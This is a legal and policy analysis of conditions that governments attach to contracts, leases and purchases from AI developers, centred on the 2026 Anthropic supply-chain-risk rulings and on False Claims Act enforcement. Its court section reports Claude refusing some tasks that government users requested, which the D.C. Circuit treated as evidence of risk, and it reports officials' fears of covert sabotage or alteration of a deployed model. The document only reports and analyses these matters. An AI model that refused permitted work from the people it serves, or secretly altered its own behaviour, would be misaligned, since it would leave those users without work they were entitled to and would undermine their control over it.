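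Agencies can avoid much of the problem by asking for documents without requiring companies to publish them. The OMB memorandum on AI purchases already works this way. According to GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, the minimum documents a vendor must supply include its acceptable use policy and model, system or data cards, which describe how a system works and performs. A buyer needs such information. But the public would learn less and could not check whether the company kept its promises.

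### Restricting what a model will output

Suppose an agency buys a chatbot and requires it to refuse questions about making nerve agents. Under *Rust*, the requirement would be valid even if the output were protected speech, because the agency would be choosing what its own service provides. A term requiring the developer to apply the same filter for every customer would govern its conduct outside the contract. A court would then have to decide whether the First Amendment protects model output or the choices behind it.

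Developers can argue that they express views when they decide how a model should answer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange users' posts according to their own standards. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden (2026) argues that the Pentagon's demand on Anthropic violated the First Amendment even apart from any retaliation. He draws on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), which held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites carrying messages she opposed. Users may also have a right to receive information from a model, even if the model itself has no rights.

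The opposing argument is that nobody at the company chooses a chatbot's exact sentences, and that the developer often cannot predict them. Justice Barrett suggested in *Moody* that platforms might have weaker protection if they left content decisions to AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined at that stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to treat a chatbot's output as speech. One trial judge's preliminary ruling settles little, and a court could protect a developer's deliberate training choices without protecting every answer the chatbot gives.

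If AI output is speech, a company-wide ban on certain answers would usually face strict scrutiny because the ban is based on content. A narrow ban on detailed instructions for nerve agents could survive, since preventing mass killing is plainly a compelling interest, but the government would still have to show that the ban stopped dangerous instructions without blocking much legitimate chemistry. A ban on criticism of the president would fail. If output is not speech, the government could regulate it much as it regulates other product features, though users would probably still challenge a ban on particular viewpoints.

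Officials can also require a model to answer, as GSA's drafts would have in some cases. Such a term looks like a product specification when it applies to the government's own copy. If it applied to the public version, it could make a developer produce material it had chosen not to produce, and Özden's argument would be strongest in that case.

### Refraining from public criticism

A contract could forbid a developer from criticising the agency that buys or tests its models. Such a term would almost certainly be invalid on free speech grounds because it would control what the developer says outside its work for the government. A developer that signed the contract might still be able to challenge the term later. In *Overbey v. Baltimore* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a settlement term that stopped a woman from publicly discussing her claims of police abuse.

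An agency can protect real secrets by forbidding a developer from disclosing classified information, unreleased test questions or another company's data. Under *Pickering* balancing, the agency would have a strong interest in keeping its tests usable, and the developer could still criticise how the agency ran them. A clause against "damaging confidence" in the testing programme would be far harder to defend because it would cover ordinary political argument.

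Officials are more likely to punish a developer's criticism without writing a term about it. The developer then has to prove the motive, and the agency can say it acted because of price, performance or security. An official's public statements can provide evidence of the motive. Anthropic brought a retaliation claim in its 2026 suit against the Pentagon. Calvert (2026), in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, explains that the claim depends on whether the government punished the company for publicly expressing its views on AI safety. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the Taxpayer Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) argued that the government had imposed unconstitutional conditions outside the relevant contract.

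### How drafting changes the result

Suppose a developer trains Model X on a federal site it leases and Model Y on its own land. The table compares terms tied to the site, or to the government's copy of the model, with terms that cover the whole company. Suppose also that the agency has statutory authority for each term.

| Subject | Narrow term and likely result | Company-wide term and likely result |
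|---|---|---|
| Weights | Secure X's weights while they are on the site: valid | Secure the weights of X and Y: probably valid, but doubtful if it bans publication |
| Evaluators | Let CAISI test X: valid if the lease states how it may use the data | Let CAISI test X and Y: probably valid, with a stronger trade-secret dispute over Y |
| Safety framework | Publish the tests run on X: probably valid | Publish a framework for all models: probably valid for facts, uncertain for judgements |
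| Output | Block weapons instructions on the government's copy of X: valid | Block them for all customers of X and Y: uncertain |
| Criticism | Keep the site's security plans secret: valid | Do not criticise federal AI policy: invalid |

Drafting affects the result most for terms about speech. A company-wide testing duty in a government land lease would not necessarily fail just because it covers models unrelated to the land. In *FAIR*, universities could lose funds unrelated to recruitment, but the Supreme Court upheld the condition because Congress could have required access for military recruiters directly. A developer challenging tests of unrelated models would often do better to argue that the agency lacked statutory authority.

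An output term limited to "models trained on the site" would still reach outside the programme. The developer might train a model on federal land and then sell it to millions of people, and the restriction would apply to the answers that all of them receive. A term covering only the copy that the government uses would be legally safer, because the developer could offer a different version elsewhere, much as the clinics in *Rust* could run separate projects. If a separate version were technically or commercially impossible, the developer could not use that freedom and would have a stronger claim.

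Corporate structure can also matter. A developer might lease the site through a subsidiary that accepts the speech restrictions while the parent speaks freely. This could work for a limit on what the subsidiary publishes, but not for a required statement of belief that the public would attribute to the whole company. Foreign affiliates have less protection. When the pledge against prostitution returned to the Supreme Court in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020), the Court upheld it for legally separate foreign organisations, holding that they had no First Amendment rights abroad. A US agency could therefore attach speech terms to a grant for a developer's separately incorporated London laboratory that it could not attach to a grant for the American parent.

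## The 2026 Anthropic rulings on contract terms and retaliation

A developer that objects to a contract term can normally turn down the contract. In 2026 two federal courts ruled on what the government may do to a developer that does so. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on forbidding two uses. The government then tried to exclude the company from all federal business. In August a trial court in California found most of the government's measures unlawful, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld one of them under a different statute.

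### From contract talks to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and fires without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either ban.

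In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal strikes without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, traded drafts for three months. Amodei also published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and on strikes without human control, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said publicly that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

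Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and its contractors' work. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

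The government then took four measures in five days.

| Date | Measure | Later result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out where needed | California court bars agencies from carrying it out |
| 27 February | Hegseth forbids the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to do any business with Anthropic | Set aside; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
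| 3 March | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Set aside |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes a parallel designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Upheld in Washington |

Trump and Hegseth announced the first two measures on social media about an hour apart. Anthropic received formal notice of the designations on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

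Anthropic sued in both a California court and the appeals court in Washington on 9 March, because Congress lets only the appeals court review exclusions under section 4713. The California judge suspended the other three measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary in Clearinghouse's litigation database, quotes the court weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during an active conflict.

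### The California judgment on retaliation

On 27 August, the Northern District of California applied a First Amendment retaliation test that required Anthropic to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response was severe enough to discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. As in *Umbehr*, the government could still win by proving that it *would* have taken the same measures anyway, not merely that it *could* have.

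The government argued that the case was a contract dispute and involved no protected speech. The judge answered that contract talks can raise questions of great public importance, and that Amodei had addressed the proper limits on the government's use of AI in general. The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage speech. More than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and 38 people who work in AI told the court that the measures threatened professional debate about the technology's risks.

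The judge's finding on motive relied mainly on what officials had written. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The government's entire written rationale for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The measures also came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

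The government replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. It noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and lost its federal business only after the refusal. The judge rejected this argument for three main reasons. The two bans had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and recorded no supply chain concern. Michael had also kept negotiating in private while his superiors punished the company in public, which suggested that they objected to the publicity. Finally, government lawyers had written that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, so by their account accepting the term would not have removed the danger.

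The last reason is open to dispute. Any supplier can tamper with its product, and a buyer may reasonably think a supplier that refuses is more likely to do so. But that argument needs evidence linking an open refusal to secret sabotage, and the judge found none.

### Why the measures were not ordinary contracting

The judge held that *Pickering* balancing did not apply because officials had used sovereign rather than contractual power. Customers end contracts or decline to award them, but Hegseth had also told thousands of private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic even in work unrelated to the military, and Trump had barred the company from agencies that had no part in national security. The judge saw the public denunciations as a warning to other AI companies, and deterring third parties is something a regulator does. At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that measures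 beyond keeping or ending a contract fall outside *Pickering*.

The judge added that the government would have lost under *Pickering* too. Nobody had explained how banning Claude from civilian agencies would prevent sabotage of a weapons system. Officials had also weakened their case by threatening to compel Anthropic to supply the Pentagon, and later by discussing cooperation on its newer model, Mythos.

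### Due process and the meaning of "adversary"

The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes away a protected interest. Government disparagement alone does not normally count as taking one away, but disparagement combined with the loss of a legal right does, under the "stigma-plus" rule. The designation labelled Anthropic an adversary, and the measures together took away its right to compete for federal work. The judge held that, because the government had shown no real urgency, it should have given the company notice and a chance to respond first.

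With advance notice, Anthropic could have corrected a basic error. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that a deployed model does not change by itself. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before use. In court, the government dropped Michael's warning and argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt a future version.

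The judge also held that Anthropic did not fit the statute. Congress passed what became section 3252 in 2010 to protect national security systems from tampering. It covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The judge read this as describing covert attacks, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. If stubborn bargaining made a company an adversary, the statute would barely limit whom the Secretary could exclude.

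Hegseth also skipped required steps. He declared that no milder measure would work but did not explain why. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied on Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic. Michael dated his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. The judge concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext.

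The government won on several points. The judge rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he lacked authority to give the order. Four bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration, won outright because they had not carried out the measures. Five others, including NASA and the Commerce Department, defeated one statutory claim because they had taken only interim steps. The judgment also leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and to buy from another supplier.

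The judge did not decide whether the measures were also unlawful as viewpoint discrimination, whether Anthropic had a property interest in its existing contracts, or whether an "all lawful uses" term could itself violate a developer's free speech rights.

### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agency heads exclude suppliers of risky information technology. On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

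The 2018 definition of supply chain risk is broader than the one in section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its function. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports, based on Anthropic's later petition, that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, training a model to refuse certain tasks is enough to count as manipulating it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

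The reasoning has a practical basis, since a commander whose software stops working during an operation is in the same danger whether the supplier acted from malice or conscience. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government, made a similar argument and added that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public.

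The D.C. Circuit found enough evidence of such a danger. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny links this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns about the operation with Palantir, a defence contractor, though Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

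Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, each shaped by Anthropic's training, and could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to look for a milder measure by examining every contractor's use of Claude. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the court resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because of national security.

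### Refusing a term and criticising the government

The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy for AI safety is protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. The court found that the Pentagon acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because of its support for more AI regulation.

Without some distinction of this kind, a supplier that was losing a negotiation could issue a press release and then claim that any loss of business was punishment for speech. The distinction is harder to apply to Anthropic, because its refusal and its public criticism expressed the same view in the same week, and Hegseth's post attacked both. The majority's contrast between the contract term and general support for regulation also leaves out the possibility that officials were punishing Anthropic for publicly explaining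 why it refused.

The majority also rejected the procedural claims. Section 4713 requires notice before an exclusion unless "an urgent national security interest" demands immediate action. Anthropic argued that there was no such urgency. The court held that any error was harmless because the Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and on 3 June Hegseth declined to change his mind. The due process claim failed because the need to act quickly justified hearing from Anthropic after the exclusion.

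### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson had signalled her view at the argument in May, when she used the phrase "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). In her dissent she read "manipulate" together with the nearby statutory terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Because those are hostile acts, she thought manipulation also had to involve deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

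The text partly supports each side. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law says "adversary", and the majority's reading gives that change a large effect. But "any person" only describes who can create a risk, and Henderson relied on the separate question of what that person has to do. If "manipulate" covers everything a supplier does to control its own product, the more specific verbs before it add very little.

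### Where the rulings truly conflict

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition. A supplier can therefore be a national security risk under the other statute but not under section 3252, even on the same facts.

Some of the remaining difference comes from scope. The California judge reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott order, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the section 4713 exclusion. A court could find the ban and the boycott order retaliatory and still uphold a narrower exclusion based on a real concern.

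That does not explain everything, because the California judge found the section 3252 designation retaliatory as well. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and both rested largely on Michael's memo. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the two cases arose from the same facts and record. The courts disagree on three points.

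| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the Pentagon exclude Anthropic? | Mainly its public criticism | Its refusal of the contract term |
| Could notice come after the decision? | No, since nothing urgent had happened | Yes, and an earlier notice would have changed nothing |
| Was there evidence of a real risk? | No | Yes |

The courts also disagreed about what the same incidents showed. One of Claude's refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the California judge noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the disputed military operation, but the D.C. Circuit majority thought the operation had still left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work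 when needed.

The courts differed partly in how closely they checked the government's reasoning. The majority asked whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and a fear based on a misunderstanding can be reasonable. The California judge also compared the fear with what officials did at the time, and thought they did not act as if they believed it. The California approach protects suppliers better against invented reasons, but leaves less room for a secretary who has to act on incomplete information.

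For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own contracts, including work by subcontractors, but cannot prohibit contractors and subcontractors from using Claude in unrelated business. According to Mondaq, contractors need to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing.

The appeals could change this. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that an American company had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it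 had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government had also appealed the March injunction in California, and the Ninth Circuit paused that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

### What a buyer may demand, and how it may punish refusal

Both rulings leave agencies free to insist on a contract term when they buy AI. The California judge said the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes, and the D.C. Circuit let it treat "all lawful uses" as an essential term. An agency could likewise make it essential that a developer test its model for dangerous failures or report incidents, and buy elsewhere if the developer refused.

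Penalties beyond the lost sale need separate legal authority. An agency can exclude a supplier from its contractors' work only under a statute such as section 4713, and whether an honest refusal is enough to justify exclusion depends on whether the majority's reading is upheld. A government-wide ban requires fair procedure and a motive other than punishing speech. Nobody in the case defended an order forbidding private companies to do unrelated business with the developer.

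The size of the penalty also affects how freely a developer can consent to a contract term. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even at $2 billion, refusing the term would have cost 20 times the agreement's maximum annual income. The estimate is the company's own and assumes that the boycott order would stand. But a threat of that size leaves much less room for consent because it ruins the developer's alternatives, including its sales to private customers.

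The D.C. Circuit's reading also creates a problem for safety terms. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulating it, a safeguard can become evidence that the developer is a supply chain risk. In its contract clause, GSA asks vendors to report when they weaken their guardrails, while the Pentagon could object to those same guardrails. The statute still requires an agency head to find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available, but the majority accepted a fairly brief showing on the second point.

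A later administration could use section 4713 to promote some safety obligations. Its definition of supply chain risk covers data theft and sabotage by "any person", so a secretary could argue that a developer with poorly protected model weights exposes the government to both. The argument would be much weaker against a developer that secured its weights but refused to test whether its public chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers, because that refusal would not threaten the government's systems.

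In the Anthropic dispute, the developer set the safety limits and the government used its buying power to remove them. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, so a developer that kept its limits could expect to lose the work to one without them, regardless of which side was right about the contract term.

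## Enforcing a condition, and evidence that conditions change conduct

Anthropic refused a term before agreeing to it, but a developer could instead accept a safety obligation, take the benefit and then break its promise. The agency would first have to detect the breach, which is harder for AI safety than for most contract terms. The Army can watch a tenant's backup generators start during the annual test, but it cannot see from outside whether a developer tested a model properly or who has copied the model's weights.

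### From a breach to a penalty

Agencies mostly learn of breaches from inspections, employees or the company itself. GSA's clause relies heavily on the company, since a vendor must report when its guardrails have been weakened. If the vendor doesn't report this, GSA may miss the change unless its tests happen to detect it.

Officials who suspect a breach usually send the company a notice that identifies the broken term and sets a cure period, which is time to fix the problem. The standard default clause in fixed-price federal contracts allows at least 10 days for most failures other than late delivery, long enough to hand over a missing test report. But a cure period cannot undo the theft of a model's weights, so a security term is worth little unless the agency can inspect the developer's protections and act on weaknesses before a theft.

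If the company does not fix the problem, the agency can withhold payment, or terminate the contract for default and charge the company the extra cost of a replacement. If the company successfully challenges the termination, it is usually treated as a termination for the government's convenience. Agencies can end most purchases for convenience without proving a breach, but they must pay for work already done.

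The most far-reaching contract remedy is debarment, which excludes a company from new contracts across the government, normally for up to three years. Its legal purpose is to protect the government rather than to punish, so a company that has replaced the managers at fault and improved its procedures can argue that it is now a reliable supplier.

| Remedy | Lease | Export licence | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
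| Money | Compensation, or a bond if the lease requires one | Civil and criminal fines | Withheld payment, cost of a replacement |
| Ending the benefit | Termination for default, or at will if the agency kept that right | Revocation | Termination for default or convenience |
| Exclusion | Rejection of later bids, possible debarment | Ban on exporting | Debarment |
| False certification | Prosecution; a False Claims Act suit in some cases | Penalties under the export rules | Prosecution; a False Claims Act suit |

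Unlike BIS, a landlord or buyer has to rely on the contract unless the company has also broken a law.

### When a false certification becomes fraud

Under the False Claims Act, a company that breaks a promise to the government can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The government must show that the company made a false claim for money, that it knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that the falsehood mattered to the decision to pay. An invoice for a product that arrived can still be false if the company concealed a failure to meet a security standard in the contract.

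The loss from breaching a safety term is hard to measure. Suppose an agency pays $4 million for a model after the developer falsely certifies that it ran the required tests. If a court found the untested model worthless, the developer would owe $12 million before penalties. If the missing tests reduced the model's value by only a tenth, it would owe $1.2 million.

Private whistleblowers can bring these suits on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 25% of the money if the government takes over the case, or 25% to 30% if it does not. According to Alston & Bird (2025), a former engineering director at the defence contractor Raytheon was due about 18% of an $8.4 million settlement, or $1,512,000. This reward could matter a great deal for AI safety terms, because a developer's staff know which tests it skipped and officials often do not.

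The Justice Department has focused on cybersecurity since October 2021, when it began an initiative against contractors that knowingly misrepresent their protections, as The Record reported. The table lists six settlements, drawn from the department's announcements and accounts including GRC Report's *DOJ Cracks Down on Cyber Lapses* and Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

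| Company and year | Amount | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity terms |
| MORSECORP, 2025 | $4.6 million | Claimed payment while knowing it had not met the terms |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, 2025 | $8.4 million | Broke terms in 29 contracts and subcontracts |
| Illumina, 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold insecure products to the government |
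| Aero Turbine and its owner, 2025 | $1.75 million | Omitted required controls and improperly shared defence information |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, 2026 | $13 million | Lacked security plans and submitted inaccurate assessments |

The government did not allege that ILC had suffered a cyberattack or data breach. A developer could likewise be sued over missing tests even if its model had not hurt anyone. Companies also benefit from reporting their own violations. The Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* credits Aero Turbine and its owner with cooperating after they disclosed the violations.

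But these cases are slow, and the sums are small for a large company. Raytheon settled in 2025 for $8.4 million over conduct from 2015 to 2021, and that amount was about 0.01% of its parent company's 2024 sales. An AI company that releases a new model every few months could release many more before a court ruled on the first.

The Act also fits some benefits poorly. A tenant pays the government, so in a suit over a false certification in a lease, the plaintiff may have to show that the tenant avoided a payment it owed or obtained government property by fraud. Developers that sold chatbots to agencies for $1 would owe almost nothing in triple damages, though they could still face penalties for each claim.

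Officials can weaken a later suit by ignoring a breach. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government knows of a violation and pays in full anyway, this is very strong evidence that the requirement did not matter to its decision to pay. An agency that kept paying for a model it knew the developer had not tested would therefore make a whistleblower's suit harder to win.

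None of the six settlements concerned an AI developer's testing or guardrails. GSA's clause took effect only in October 2026, which leaves little time for a breach, an investigation and a settlement. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a poor guide to what would happen if a developer broke a condition, because Anthropic had refused the disputed term and so could not break it.

### Who cannot sue

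A dangerous model would mostly harm people who have no contract with its developer, and those people usually cannot enforce a safety term in a federal contract. The main precedent concerns drug prices. Drug companies that want their products covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, must sign an agreement with the health department to charge certain hospitals and clinics no more than a ceiling price. Santa Clara County in California, which ran several of these clinics, sued nine drug companies for allegedly overcharging them.

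In *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit. Congress had given clinics no right to sue under the pricing statute, and because the agreements only repeated the statute's terms, a suit on the agreement would have evaded that choice. The justices also worried that thousands of clinics could bring conflicting cases and take control of the programme away from the department.

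A testing term in a land lease might be treated differently, because it would probably not copy a duty from a statute. The Supreme Court noted that the county had not alleged breach of any duty that arose only from the contract. It also left open whether an agency may expressly give outsiders a right to sue. An agency could try this for a limited group, such as customers whose data a tenant exposed, but developers would resist a term whose cost they could not estimate.

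Even with a right to sue, outsiders would need evidence. Congress had barred the health department from revealing the companies' prices, so clinics could not easily tell whether they had paid too much. People harmed by a model would have the same difficulty if the developer's test results were confidential.

### A threat too costly to use

Another weakness of the drug programme was that the department could only order refunds or end a company's agreement, and ending it also ended Medicaid coverage for the company's drugs, on which patients relied. Government inspectors found that officials lacked the means to enforce the prices and estimated that clinics had overpaid by $3.9 million in June 2005 alone. In 2010 Congress added fines, which let officials punish an overcharge without ending coverage of the drugs.

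An agency that depends on an AI supplier has the same problem. A penalty discourages a breach only if

chance of detection × chance that officials impose the penalty × size of the penalty > savings from the breach

The developer in the earlier procurement example earns $150 million a year from federal sales and would spend $20 million on tests. If the agency detects half of all breaches and always ends the contract when it does, skipping the tests costs the developer $75 million on average, so it complies. But if officials use the model every day and would end the contract for only one in ten detected breaches, the average cost falls to $7.5 million, and the developer saves money by skipping the tests. A smaller penalty would make compliance worthwhile again if officials always imposed it. Withholding $50 million for every detected breach, for example, would cost the developer $25 million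 on average.

A landlord loses leverage once the data centre is running. Before construction, the Army can easily turn a tenant away. Later, ending the lease would stop the rent, disrupt the base's emergency power and interrupt service to customers who had done nothing wrong. The tenant knows this, so it may take a threat to end the lease less seriously. An agency could keep some leverage by releasing land in stages, such as by allowing a second building only after the tenant completes the first year's tests.

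Buyers of frontier models face the problem too, because few companies make them. Even a government eager to punish a supplier could not stop using its product immediately. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he allowed six months to phase it out where needed.

### Hospitals that desegregated to join Medicare

In 1966 the federal government denied payments under Medicare, its new health insurance programme for older people, to Southern hospitals that still segregated patients by race. Hospitals badly wanted the money, and many changed their policies to qualify. Economists have since disagreed about whether Black patients' health improved as a result.

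In *The Federal Effort to Desegregate Southern Hospitals*, Anderson, Charles and Rees (2020) compared infant deaths across counties in five Deep South states, using the different dates on which counties gained a Medicare-certified hospital. They found no effect of certification on the gap between Black and white infant mortality, though a few Black mothers may have stopped giving birth at home with a midwife.

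An earlier study by the economists Douglas Almond, Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone was more favourable. It linked hospital integration to a sharp fall in deaths among Black infants after their first month, especially from diarrhoea and pneumonia, which hospitals could treat. Other anti-poverty programmes were expanding at the same time, however, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the Medicare condition. The later study is also limited because it does not assess long-term effects, according to Medical Xpress' *Hospital desegregation didn't improve mortality rate for Black infants* (2020).

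The condition was strong because hospitals had to satisfy inspectors before Medicare paid them. But according to the Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Why Hospital Desegregation Did Little to Close the Black-White Infant Mortality Rate* (2020), the inspectors looked mainly at whether hospitals assigned patients to rooms, wards and caregivers without regard to race. They did not examine the biases and other barriers that affected the care patients then received. Anderson and colleagues concluded that ending open discrimination was not enough to give Black infants the same health outcomes as white infants.

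An AI testing condition could produce the same gap between compliance and results. Officials can easily confirm that a developer signed an agreement with CAISI and gave its testers access. They would find it much harder to tell whether the developer took a bad result seriously, unless the condition also required it to fix serious faults before release.

### Employers that stopped being contractors

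Some conditions continue to affect conduct after the benefit ends. A 1965 executive order required larger federal contractors to make good-faith efforts to employ minority workers in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Miller (2017) used records from 1978 to 2004 to study what happened when companies became contractors and when they stopped. His main sample covered 36,030 workplaces that came under the rule and later left it.

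Before companies won their first contract, the Black share of their employees followed the same trend as at companies that never had one. Five years after the first contract, the share had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points, from about 13.5%. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the last contract, although the companies no longer had to comply.

Miller argues that the rule led employers to invest in better ways of finding and assessing applicants, such as trained recruiters and job tests. Once a company had paid for these, it had good reason to keep using them. He could not rule out other explanations, such as employers changing their beliefs about Black workers.

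The result came without strict enforcement. Officials reviewed about 1% of covered workplaces in 2004. Up to 2001 they had debarred only 43 of the more than 500,000 companies that had held contracts since 1972, and about 60% of those later regained their eligibility. Settlements were more common and brought in $34.5 million in 2004, so employers did face some risk short of losing their contracts.

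Other researchers have found much smaller effects. Fidan Ana Kurtulus estimated in 2016 that the rule raised the Black share by less than 0.1 percentage points, and that this effect disappeared within about four years. The Richmond Fed explains that she compared contractors with non-contractors, whereas Miller thought the right comparison was between companies that had ever held a contract and those that never had. If former contractors keep hiring more Black workers, counting them as non-contractors understates the rule's effect.

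Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022) followed Miller's approach with later census data, from 2000 to 2014, and found no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group. The finding is provisional because their draft carries a notice that it no longer reflects the state of the project. The rule may have worked in earlier decades and then stopped changing what employers did.

If Miller is right, the AI safety terms most likely to have lasting effects are those that require an investment with continuing commercial value. A developer that has built secure storage for its weights, or software that tests models automatically, may keep using it after its lease or contract ends. A 30-day delay before each release costs money every time and would probably end with the obligation.

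### Defence suppliers that graded their own security

The Pentagon's cybersecurity terms are the closest parallel to a duty to protect model weights. For years, defence contractors promised to follow a federal standard for protecting sensitive information but mostly assessed their own compliance. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited a group of contractors and found that they did not consistently use required protections such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication.

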